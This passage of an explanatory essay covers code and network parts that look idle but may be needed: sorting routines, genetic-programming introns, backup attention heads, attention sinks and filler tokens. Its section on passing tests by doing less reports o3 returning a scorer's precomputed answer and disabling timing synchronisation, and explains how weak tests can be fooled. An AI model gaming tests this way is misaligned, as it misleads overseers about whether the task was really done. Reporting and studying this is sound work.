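Passing all 13 cases proves that the whole routine is correct, but not that its last part will work elsewhere. LLVM's routine for five numbers, as Tunney translates it, uses the shortened part three times, and each use relies on earlier steps to put two of the numbers in order. A programmer who rearranged those steps could break the routine without changing the part that fails. The comment in the library helps because it states the assumption where the code relies on it.

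### How much the missing move gained

DeepMind reported that the new routines made the LLVM library up to 70 percent faster for short lists and about 1.7 percent faster for lists of more than 250,000 numbers. The supplement gives the changes in running time for each processor. For 32-bit unsigned integers they were:

| Length of list | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55% | −51% | −60% |
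| 5 | −71% | −61% | −70% |
| 16 | −9% | −5% | −3% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | No clear change |

For numbers with a decimal point, the Intel processor was about 2 percent slower on lists of 16 and 1 percent slower on the longest lists. According to LLVM's record of the original contribution, the new routines are replacements for integer types only.

Removing one of 18 instructions can hardly halve the running time. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gain to both the missing move and the absence of branches, without separating the two. The ARM results suggest that the branches matter far more. An ARM processor can write the result of a conditional choice to a third register, so a compare-and-swap needs no spare copy. Tunney's ARM version of the routine has no such moves to remove, yet the time to sort three numbers on ARM still fell by half. Even on x86, as Ullrich and Hack note, a modern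 processor can handle a move between registers by relabelling them, so the move mostly takes up space and decoding effort.

Tunney compared a sorting program that used the new routines with one that had no special routines for short lists. On an Intel Core i9 processor, the first sorted 255 megabytes per second and the second sorted 275. This result is consistent with DeepMind's figures, which compare the new routines with LLVM's old ones. It shows that a program can still be slower with an improved component than without that component at all. However, the difference is only about 7 percent and was measured on one machine, so the layout of the code in memory may have contributed.

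*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) challenged both the length and the speed of the routine for sorting three numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues had stated that no program with fewer than 17 instructions exists, but Neri gives one with 14, which uses a loop, and one with 15, which looks up the final positions in a small table. Ullrich and Hack later confirmed that 17 is the minimum if the program may use only moves, comparisons and conditional moves.

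Neri's fastest version is an ordinary C++ function that performs three complete compare-and-swaps, including the copy that AlphaDev omitted. Two common compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine. In six comparisons with different compilers and processors, AlphaDev's routine took between 1.06 and 1.29 times as long as Neri's. The copy may not explain the difference in speed, because the two programs also arrange their instructions differently, but omitting it did not guarantee a faster program.

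Ullrich and Hack found the same when they timed all 5,602 of their routines. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds to sort a set of random lists and the slowest took 10.9, although all have the same number of instructions. AlphaDev's routine took 6.7 milliseconds. Inside a complete quicksort program, the difference between the fastest routine and AlphaDev's shrank to about 4 percent.

Among AlphaDev's programs that sort up to five numbers and contain branches, longer ones tended to run faster, with a correlation of −0.68 between length and running time. For a programming competition problem, AlphaDev's 29-instruction solution ran faster than a human's 13-instruction solution because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. A reward based only on shortness would have favoured the human's solution.

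### Passing the tests by doing less

The lung simulation and the sorting routines kept their purpose even when a deletion went wrong. Other optimisers have raised their scores by deleting features the program was meant to have. Early systems for automatic bug repair made random changes to a faulty program until it passed a set of tests, including one that had failed because of the bug. Deleting the feature that contains the bug is often the easiest way to pass the tests. Suppose a photo viewer crashes when a picture has a damaged caption. If the tests check only that the file opens, the viewer will pass them once the code that reads captions is deleted.

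Qi, Long and colleagues examined the repairs from three automatic program-repair systems in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). The best known, GenProg, had correctly repaired only 2 of 105 bugs. The overwhelming majority of the reported repairs amounted to deleting functionality, and some introduced security holes. The researchers then built a system called Kali that could only delete functionality. It produced at least as many correct repairs as the other systems, which suggests that their more elaborate edits had contributed little.

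Language models that write GPU code may also leave out necessary work, because a kernel that skips it runs very fast. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR describes what happened when OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast kernel. Its code skipped the entire calculation, found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the synchronisation that the scoring program needed to time the kernel accurately.

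One defence is to run a kernel several times on different random inputs. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* reports that language models sometimes write kernels that look plausible but fail to compile or fail this kind of test. These failures may be accidental, but the test would also catch a kernel that stores one answer and returns it every time.

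Testing with different random seeds would not catch every kernel that skips the computation. Suppose a kernel must average a million random numbers between 0 and 1. The average is almost always within 0.001 of 0.5, so if the test accepts errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that ignores its input and returns 0.5 will pass with any random seed. A list of all ones would expose the error.

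## Can code be useless to the program but useful to the search that produced it?

Genetic programming uses evolutionary search to find programs, and the programs it evolves build up instructions that have no effect. These are called introns, after the stretches of a gene that cells cut out before making a protein. Some researchers think introns help the search find good programs, even though the finished program doesn't need them. Others think they slow the search down.

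### Finding the idle instructions

*On Linear Genetic Programming* (Brameier, 2004) studies programs that are plain lists of instructions. Each instruction writes to a register, and one register holds the output at the end. Introns are instructions that don't affect the output. They are structural if they write to a register whose value never reaches the output, and semantic if they write to a register the output depends on but leave the output unchanged.

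Structural introns are easy to find by working backwards, as a compiler does with dead code. Because these programs have no loops, a single pass from the last line to the first is enough:

1. Start a list of needed registers with the output register.
2. Move up to the next instruction that writes to a needed register, and mark it.
3. Take that register off the list, because the instruction replaces whatever the register held before. If the instruction runs only under a condition, mark the condition as well and leave the register on the list, because the old value survives when the condition is false.
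4. Add the registers that the marked lines read, and go back to step 2.

The lines that remain unmarked at the end are structural introns. Here is the procedure on a short program whose output is `r0`, starting from the bottom:

| Line | Instruction | Registers needed after it | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | `r2 = r3 + 1` | `r0` | No |
| 5–6 | `if r1 > 5: r0 = r2 * 2` | `r0` | Yes |
| 4 | `r3 = r0 + r2` | `r0`, `r1`, `r2` | No |
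| 3 | `r0 = r2 - 3` | `r0`, `r1`, `r2` | Yes |
| 2 | `r2 = r1 * r1` | `r1`, `r2` | Yes |
| 1 | `r0 = r1 + 7` | `r1` | No |

Line 7 does use the result of line 4, but nothing uses the result of line 7.

The pass that removes structurally ineffective instructions takes about as long as running the program on one test input. Brameier's system does this before scoring each program and runs only the stripped copy, but keeps the full version in the population. On one task, the average program had 140 instructions and only 60 were structurally effective, so the stripped copies ran about 2.3 times as fast.

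Semantic introns are harder to find. The procedure keeps `r0 = r0 * 1`, and it also keeps this group if the output depends on `r0`:

```
r2 = r0 + r0
r1 = r2 - r0
r0 = r1 + 0
```

Together the three lines restore `r0` to its old value. If nothing else uses `r1` and `r2`, deleting all three is safe, but deleting only the first is not. The line `r0 = r1 * 0` creates introns elsewhere because it makes earlier work on `r1` useless unless something else reads that register. Brameier recommends leaving the constant 0 out of the language because it is of little use in calculations and makes semantic introns easy to produce.

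Code behind a condition that is never true is also a semantic intron, but a condition that is false for every test input may still be true for other inputs. If no test input is above 50, an instruction that runs only when `r1 > 100` looks unnecessary, like the boundary checks in the lung simulation. Brameier gives a separate, weaker definition for instructions that have no effect on the test cases and warns that removing them may change what the program does with new data.

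### Why idle code accumulates

Langdon and Banzhaf, in *Repeated Sequences in Linear Genetic Programming Genomes*, evolved programs that predict the next value in a chaotic series of numbers. The initial programs averaged seven instructions, but the longest programs soon reached or nearly reached the limit of 500. Most instructions in the best programs had no effect on the output. One of the best programs had 63 effective instructions, and in three runs the best program had only one.

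One of the three main explanations for this growth, the protection theory, holds that idle code protects the working code from damage. Suppose a program has 10 effective instructions, each new copy undergoes three random changes, and any change to an effective instruction breaks the copy. With no other code, every copy breaks. With 90 idle instructions added, the chance that all three changes miss the effective instructions is about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. The two programs have the same score, but only the longer one leaves working descendants. Thompson's suggestion about why his circuit used so few cells relies on the same idea.

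This protection depends on the number of hits staying the same as the program grows. If each instruction instead had a 30 percent chance of being hit, the chance of all ten effective instructions being missed would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, no matter how much idle code surrounded them.

The removal bias theory concerns crossover, in which two programs exchange pieces. Suppose two programs of equal length swap a piece of 2 instructions for a piece of 20. One child becomes 18 instructions longer and the other 18 shorter, so the average length doesn't change. But the shorter child has lost 20 instructions of its parent's code and is more likely to be broken. If selection discards it, the average length of the survivors goes up. The theory was developed for tree-structured programs, and Brameier found no clear bias of this kind in linear ones.

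According to the drift theory, programs grow because there are many more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour. Langdon and Banzhaf's language has 34,816 possible instructions, and seven-eighths of them write to a register other than the output register. Adding any of these to the end of a program leaves its output unchanged, so every program has at least 30,464 equivalents that are one instruction longer. A search that wanders among equally good programs will therefore tend towards longer ones. Brameier objects that a search visits only the programs its edits can reach, and that some kinds of edit produce little growth.

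### Experiments on growth

All three explanations require selection. Langdon and Banzhaf checked this by choosing the winners at random, and with ordinary crossover the programs stayed short. Programs did grow without selection under a variant of crossover that sometimes attached the copied piece to the end of a program without removing anything.

Langdon and Banzhaf also replaced the copied piece with random instructions. Programs then grew much less, and the best had between 18 and 76 instructions. They had predicted such a limit. About 21 random instructions are enough to overwrite all eight registers, which destroys the input data, and the average inserted piece reaches that length when programs have about 84 instructions. Programs can therefore keep growing only if long insertions are often harmless.

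Brameier tested the role of harmless changes directly, using a search that mostly inserted or deleted one instruction at a time. In separate experiments, the search rejected every offspring that scored worse than its parent, or every offspring with the same score (a neutral change). The average program lengths over 100 runs were:

| Task | All offspring accepted | Worse ones rejected | Neutral ones rejected |
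|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican hat | 140 | 139 | 38 |
| Distance | 78 | 78 | 24 |
| Spiral | 128 | 117 | 37 |
| Three chains | 132 | 124 | 34 |

Rejecting neutral changes shortened the programs by about 70 percent, while rejecting harmful ones made little difference. Idle code was evidently building up through repeated neutral insertions. This growth also reinforces itself, because the more idle code a program has, the more likely its next change is to be neutral. For some tasks, Brameier had set the search to favour insertions over deletions, which probably added to the growth, but rejecting neutral changes kept programs short on those tasks too.

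These results count against removal bias as a general explanation, because the programs grew even though every deletion removed a single instruction. They fit the drift theory well but are less decisive about protection. Even when the search rejects harmful offspring, a program with a lot of idle code still has more of its offspring accepted than a compact program does.

With crossover, a single change can insert a long piece of code, and idle code can arrive together with an improvement. Rejecting neutral offspring under crossover reduced the average length on the Mexican hat task only from 180 to 170, partly because the programs were already close to their maximum length. When Brameier raised the maximum to 1,000 instructions, rejecting neutral offspring slowed growth more than rejecting harmful ones, although harmful changes were three times as common. Soule and colleagues had earlier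 attributed growth to harmful changes, after an experiment that accepted only offspring better than their parents. Brameier points out that this experiment also excluded neutral changes.

### Does the search benefit?

The same experiments show whether the search found better programs with idle code or without it. Brameier also ran a version that rejected only changes confined to structural introns, including insertions of new ones. The figures below are the average errors of the best programs, so lower is better, and they are comparable only within a row:

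| Task | All offspring accepted | All neutral changes rejected | Changes confined to structural introns rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican hat | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Distance | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Spiral | 13.6 | 20.0 | 13.1 |
| Three chains | 15.5 | 24.6 | 12.9 |

Without neutral changes, the search did at least as well on the first two tasks, which involve approximating a function, but much worse on the other two, which involve sorting points into classes. It did no worse on any task when it rejected only changes to structural introns, so the neutral changes that helped must have been in code connected to the output. Their benefit may be indirect, since programs in the last column grew to about twice the length of those in the middle column on the classification tasks, and they may have needed the extra length.

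A harmless change can also prepare for a useful one. For example, the DNA program from the GPU study had idle writes that later edits put to use. The search might never have found this combination if it had rejected every change that brought no immediate gain. However, the writes are no longer idle in the finished program.

In Ferreira's gene expression programming, some code stays idle in the finished program although the search could not have worked without it. Each program is a string of symbols with a fixed length. The computer reads it from the left until it has a complete formula, and ignores the rest. Ferreira's book *Gene Expression Programming* (2002) prints a 13-symbol solution to the task of finding a formula for a³ + a² + a + 1:

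```
*++*//aaaaaaa    means    (a*a + a/a) * (a/a + a)
```

The language has no numbers, so `a/a` has to supply the 1. All 13 symbols are in use. If a random change turns the fourth symbol into `a`, the formula becomes shorter:

```
*++a//aaaaaaa    means    (a + a/a) * (a/a + a)
```

The last two symbols are now idle, and deleting them would not change the result. But if a later change turned the fourth symbol back into `*`, the formula would need two more symbols to multiply and would be incomplete without the idle ones. The spare symbols at the end ensure that every random change produces a valid program. Ferreira (2002), in *Genetic Representation and Genetic Neutrality in Gene Expression Programming*, considers this the spare symbols' most fundamental role. They can also collect changes that take effect later.

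Ferreira then measured how often the search succeeded with strings of different lengths, using 100 runs for each. The first task used 30 programs and 50 generations, and the harder second task used 50 programs and 100 generations:

| Target | Shortest string | Best length | Longest string |
|---|---|---|---|
| a³ + a² + a + 1 | 2% (13 symbols) | 76% (37) | 32% (169) |
| 4n⁴ + 3n³ + 2n² + n | 1% (29 symbols) | 43% (79) | 16% (169) |

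Ferreira concludes that a certain amount of redundancy is essential for efficient evolution. Some spare room clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of idle code. A longer string also allows many more correct formulas, including needlessly long ones. One solution in a 37-symbol string used 31 of the symbols, 14 of them in parts that cancelled out or otherwise contributed nothing. With only 13 symbols, few correct formulas fit. A stricter test would compare searches that can reach equally long formulas but differ in how much idle code they allow.

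In another experiment, Ferreira gave each program several strings and added their results. Two strings of 13 symbols raised the success rate on the first task from 2 to 94 percent, and two strings of 29 raised it on the second from 1 to 73 percent. With ten strings, the rates fell to 61 and 11 percent. The task itself became easier because both targets are sums, so one string can produce a³ + a while the other produces a² + 1.

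Ferreira notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether introns help. Nine years later, the survey *Neutrality in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011) still pointed to open issues. Part of the disagreement probably comes from treating all idle code alike. Brameier's search could work without structural introns because it could insert a new instruction wherever one was needed, whereas Ferreira's strings have a fixed length and need their spare symbols already in place.

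### Removing idle code when the search is over

Once a search has ended, no later edit can bring a structural intron back into use, and the program no longer needs protection from random changes. Anyone who wants only the program's output can then delete its structural introns, even if the search depended on them. Most of the 1,377 edits that the GPU study discarded were probably leftovers that could also be deleted. But if the program may be used to start another search, it is safer to keep the full version as well. In machine code, deleting an idle instruction also moves the instructions after it, so the program's speed needs to be checked again. Instructions that have been shown to be idle only on the test inputs should stay unless there is a separate argument that they are idle on all other inputs.

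*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) kept idle code during the search and removed it afterwards. The search started from empty programs and basic mathematical operations, and evolved complete machine-learning algorithms that learn from labelled examples and then classify new ones. To limit growth, it was twice as likely to remove an instruction as to add one.

Many edits still had no effect, such as adding an instruction that writes to an address nothing reads. The system first ran each program for 10 training steps and 10 test examples to avoid rescoring the same algorithm. If the 20 predictions matched those of an earlier program, it reused that program's score. This made the search about four times as fast. But the system kept the duplicates in the population because they may behave differently after further edits.

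The raw programs were hard to understand, so Real and colleagues removed redundant instructions by static analysis, which examines a program without running it. They also looked for pieces of code that had appeared in several independent searches, and tested whether those pieces mattered by removing them or inserting them into simpler algorithms. Some code needed rewriting instead of removal. For example, an evolved program might multiply a vector by itself only because the product happened to be a good value for a setting such as the learning rate. The product could be a poor value on a different task, so the researchers replaced such expressions with constants they could tune.

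The best algorithm reached 84.06 percent accuracy in distinguishing pairs of image categories, compared with 82.22 percent for a simple neural network designed by hand. It also contains an assignment that looks redundant. The algorithm has one function that makes predictions and another that learns from the correct answers, and both use a table of weights, W. In outline:

```
Predict:   make a prediction using W
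           W = sum of the weights from all training steps so far

Learn:     W = the latest weights
           adjust W using the correct answer
```

During training the two functions alternate, so `Learn` always overwrites the sum before anything uses it. The last line of `Predict` therefore looks like a dead store. After training, however, only `Predict` runs. From the second prediction on, the algorithm uses the sum of all the past weights, which works much like averaging them, a known way to improve accuracy. Ablation confirmed that this step was useful. Someone who simplified the program based only on its behavior during training would see no change after deleting the line, but would lose the benefit after training.

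## Do trained neural networks contain parts that look idle and are needed?

A trained neural network is also a program made by optimisation. People choose the formula, and training sets the numbers in it, called weights. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to bring the output closer to the right answer. As in evolutionary search, no step records what any particular weight is for.

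Most of the evidence comes from language models. These models split a text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and predict the next one. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which compute weighted averages like the ones in NVIDIA's kernel to bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer also contains a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both add their results to each token's list. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

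The obvious way to test whether attention heads are needed is to disable them one at a time. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that Michel, Levy and Neubig did this in 2019 to the 144 heads of BERT, an early Google model, and found that most contributed very little.

### Heads that take over

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues a text that ends "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scored "Mary" higher than "John" by an average margin of 3.56. Three attention heads appeared to do most of the final step, copying the right name to the output. Yet when the researchers disabled all three at once, the margin fell by only 5 percent.

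After the knockout, other heads took over. Wang and colleagues called the eight that then had the largest direct effect backup name movers. In the intact model, four resembled the three main heads, two copied both names equally, and two favoured "John".

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the takeover more closely. In its version of the experiment, disabling the three main heads reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Disabling the main heads while holding the backups at their ordinary outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had been limiting the drop.

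To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of disabling each head with and without the three main heads present, and rank the heads by how much larger the effect is without them. This is close to calculating the epistasis between each head and the main three. The method ranked a known backup above another head chosen at random 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ordinary one-at-a-time ablation and 50 percent for guessing. The method requires knowing the main heads first. With other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent.

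Backups can't come only from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was the cause, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes attention layers that compensate for one another in models trained without it.

Some of the compensation happens without a backup. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single heads in several model families on ordinary text. The compensation was partial and varied greatly from token to token, and they attribute perhaps 30 percent of it to normalisation, a step that divides the list of numbers by its overall size. Suppose the size is 10, one head adds 5 to the right answer and everything else adds 40. The score is 45 / 10 = 4.5, and without the head it should drop to 4.0. But removing the head also shrinks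 the list, say to 9.5, so the score drops only to about 4.2 (40 / 9.5), even though no other component has changed. Normalisation doesn't explain the backups in GPT-2, which stood out even more clearly when Gong and colleagues held it fixed.

The word "backup" suggests a part that does nothing until another part fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such parts are active all along. They had four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each (units of the feed-forward blocks) that carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect. They then changed the signal in these neurons by degrees. A dose of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

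```
contribution = own + slope × dose
```

Suppose a component has an own value of 1 and a slope of −3. In the intact model it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the right answer. When the signal is gone, it contributes +1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, but someone who compared only these two contributions would conclude that it had switched on to repair the damage.

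Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads the experiment could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. A true reserve would produce a flat line that then bends. Lines fitted to three doses predicted two further doses fairly well, which counts against a sharp bend, though a gentle curve might fit too. The evidence from the four larger models comes from a single task. If the account is right, a backup head is more like a line of code that subtracts part of another line's result than a second check that never triggers.

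Parts that work against each other seem common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. This happens on nearly every token in intact models, and the correction grows roughly in proportion to what it corrects. Weakening one layer therefore also weakens the correction, which hides some of the effect. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so its backup heads need another explanation.

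Some abilities have no backup that researchers can find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models used to handle the concept of animacy and searched the rest for a replacement. It found almost nothing, although the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections. Whether a part has a backup can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined two attention heads that help with ambiguous words in the tiny model Pythia-14M. Partway through training, disabling both heads did far more damage than disabling either one alone. By the end, disabling one of them did nearly as much as disabling both.

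### Tokens and numbers without content

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) studies how models can handle endless conversations without running out of memory. The simplest approach is to keep only the most recent tokens. The paper tests this approach on a book using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

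| What Llama-2-13B kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The first four tokens of a book contain almost no information about a sentence thousands of words later, and line breaks contain even less, but the model needed tokens in those positions.

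Xiao and colleagues explain this by how attention weights are calculated. A head's weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. In such cases, trained models put much of the weight on the first token, which every later token can attend to. A token used this way is called an attention sink. Suppose the first token has an attention score of 4 and three other tokens each have a score of 0. The weights are proportional to e⁴ (about 55) for the first token and 1 for each of the others, so the first token gets 95 percent and the others less than 2 percent each. If the first token drops out of memory, the other three get 33 percent each, about 19 times as much as before, and later layers receive a strong signal where they normally get almost none.

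Extreme activations often accompany sinks. An activation is a number that a network computes while it runs. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found up to four activations in LLaMA2-7B that were far larger than the rest, the largest about 10,000 times the median. They occurred on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Setting these four to zero at one layer cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, while doing the same to four ordinary activations had no effect. Setting the four to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94 percent, which suggests that the model needs these activations even though their values hardly depend on the input.

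Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. These are some of the perplexities on a set of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
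| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

The extreme values are essential in some models and almost unnecessary in others. Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that distinguishes the two kinds of model without running the test.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the extreme values produce sinks. An early feed-forward block adds enormous numbers to a few entries in the first token's list. Normalisation then divides the list by its size, which makes the other entries negligible. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same input for almost any word in first position, and a head can easily learn to direct its spare attention there. Near the end of the network, another block cancels the enormous numbers by adding their negatives.

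A few individual weights seem to cause the extreme values. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the "super weights" that earlier research had located in OLMo-7B. The model's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, and four other models collapsed in the same way. In five further models, zeroing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect.

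A language model can work without sinks or extreme values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. Replacing the usual normalisation reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 153 and left perplexity about the same (10.0 against 10.1), but sinks still formed. Another change, which lets each head scale down its own output depending on the input, removed the sinks as well, with little loss in performance. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such gates improved models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. A sink is therefore needed in the same way as edit 6 in the DNA program. The rest of the finished program relies on it, but a different program could do the same job without it.

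Some designers now provide a sink on purpose. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models give each head an extra learned score that takes a share of the attention that would otherwise go to the tokens. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards this share, so a head can attend to nothing. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial of the same device, but the first token remained a sink in several heads, and the final design leaves the device out. Sinks still appear in recent models. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) describes a version of Qwen, Qwen3.6, that repeatedly enters and leaves a sink-like state from layer to layer.

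Image models have a similar feature. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) examined one whose designers added four "register" tokens that correspond to no part of the picture, and found that these registers received nearly all the sink attention. Most of the resulting sinks contributed almost nothing to the attention heads' output, but a minority spread information across the image.

### Zero, an average or another input's value

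There is only one way to delete an instruction from a program, but disabling part of a neural network means replacing it with some other number, and whether the part looks idle can depend on which number is used.

Wang and colleagues point out that replacing a component's output with zero is arbitrary, because later parts of the network may rely on its average output as a constant. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. A third method, resample ablation, substitutes the component's output on a different input.

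Ahmad and colleagues place all three on their scale of doses. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 when a statement is true and 8 when it is false, and the model is reading a true statement:

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | +1 |
| Average of the two | 9 | 0 |
| Value from a false statement | 8 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −9 |

Of the three replacements, only the average removes the signal. Replacing the neuron's value with zero sends a "false" signal nine times as strong as any false statement would, so the damage may be a poor measure of what the neuron normally contributes. Zero would be neutral if the two values were 1 and −1. With resampling, the size of the change depends on the substitute input, and a value from another true statement might change nothing.

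The massive activations are an extreme case of the same problem. Their averages are in the hundreds or thousands, so zero is far outside the range that later layers normally receive. Zero ablation tests whether the network needs a component's output at all, while mean ablation tests whether it needs that output to vary with the input. A component that always supplies the same necessary constant will therefore look essential under zero ablation and idle under mean ablation. Sun, Chen and colleagues confirmed that the constant mattered in GPT-2. When they trained the model with explicit constants built into its attention, the massive activations never developed.

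Setting parts of a network to zero generally makes more of them look necessary than setting them to their average. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components to preserve performance when it zeroed the rest. But in networks that classify images, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. A likely reason is that many of these units detect features that most pictures lack. For example, a unit that is at 0 for nine pictures and at 10 for the tenth has an average of 1, a value it never takes.

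Optimal ablation uses whichever constant does the least damage, rather than one chosen in advance, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. This avoids the damage caused by a poorly chosen constant, but it would still class the massive activations as dispensable.

### Filler text

Some language models answer better when the prompt contains text with no information in it. The part that looks idle here is in the input, not the network. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) traces the idea to Goyal and colleagues, who in 2024 gave models special "pause" tokens to allow extra computation. Later experiments added dots, spaces or numbers instead.

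The usual explanation is that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token. If it must answer immediately after the question, it has only a few positions at which to process the complete question. Fifty dots add fifty more positions, each of which can use the question, and the answer can use all of them. The dots allow more parallel computation but don't add layers, so they can't replace a long chain of steps.

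*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested this on problems that require recalling two numbers and adding them. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1 to 24.1 percent, and fifty counting numbers raised Kimi K2's from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. Filler placed before the question gave no improvement, which fits the explanation, because the computation at each token can use only that token and those before it. The paper also cites Ryan Greenblatt's finding that commercial models improve smoothly on harder problems as the filler gets longer.

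Other results show that filler does more than give a model extra positions for computation. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), filler such as spaces, line breaks and full stops raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 12.4 percentage points, with smaller models generally gaining more. But more than 64 padding tokens, which also carry no information, severely reduced accuracy in all but one of the models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the model solved 90.6 percent of four-digit multiplications. Adding Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, while animal or colour names reduced accuracy to nearly zero. If only the extra positions mattered, animal names should have worked about as well as numbers. The paper suggests that some fillers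 change what kind of output the model produces.

Deleting filler therefore poses the same problem as deleting the unread write in the GPU program. Deleting the dots removes the extra positions and also changes the text around the answer. Replacing the dots with another filler of the same length separates the two effects, as replacing the write with a do-nothing instruction of the same size would in the GPU program.

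### Where the comparison with code breaks down

Anyone who knows the language can see why `y = y * 1` looks redundant, but nobody can tell whether a weight of 0.013 is needed just by reading it. Researchers call an attention head idle when an experiment shows that replacing its output has little effect, and that conclusion can be wrong because of the inputs or the replacement value. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that parts more likely look redundant because researchers examine one narrow task. A backup name mover head may be used regularly in sentences that contain no names, just as the lung simulation's boundary checks mattered only on a larger grid.

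Working backwards from the output, as a compiler does to find surplus code, would keep almost everything in a neural network, because nearly every weight has some path to the output. Comparing weights can still suggest which parts to test. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the main neurons write with the direction that each later component reads. The closeness of the match predicted how the components ranked by steepness of slope, with a correlation of 0.73. Testing is still necessary because the match doesn't show whether a component helps or opposes the main neurons.

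Unlike an instruction, which is either present or absent, a part of a network can also be weakened by degrees. An experimenter can reduce a head's output by a tenth and see whether the effect is a tenth as large. This is how Ahmad and colleagues could distinguish a steady counterweight from a reserve that switches on. But adjusting an important part by itself can also do harm. When Subramanian and colleagues retrained only the 4,096 largest weights of the model OLMo-1B on science questions, its accuracy fell from about 61 to 26 percent, roughly the level of guessing. Retraining the same number of randomly chosen weights, in the type of layer where most of the largest ones lie, raised accuracy to 64 percent.

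## What can a reviewer rely on when nobody knows why the code is there?

Programs written by language models are ordinary code, often with clear names and comments, so a reviewer can usually work out what each line does. It is harder to tell whether the program needs a given line, and there may be nobody to ask.

### How much model-written code is surplus

Developers usually propose a change to a shared project as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the main program. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) tracked the Python functions in 1,664 merged pull requests that AI agents had opened in 197 projects. The agents originally added 12,343 functions, of which 323, or 2.6 percent, were gone by the time the requests were merged. About three-quarters of the requests were merged without any revision, so all their functions remained. In the other requests,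 9.9 percent of the functions were gone.

Neither figure measures how much of the code was surplus. Reviewers sometimes delete a useful function because the requirements have changed, and a useless function that nobody notices counts as a survivor. The study looked only at whole functions, so it could not detect a line that did nothing inside a useful one, and it did not test what broke when a function was deleted.

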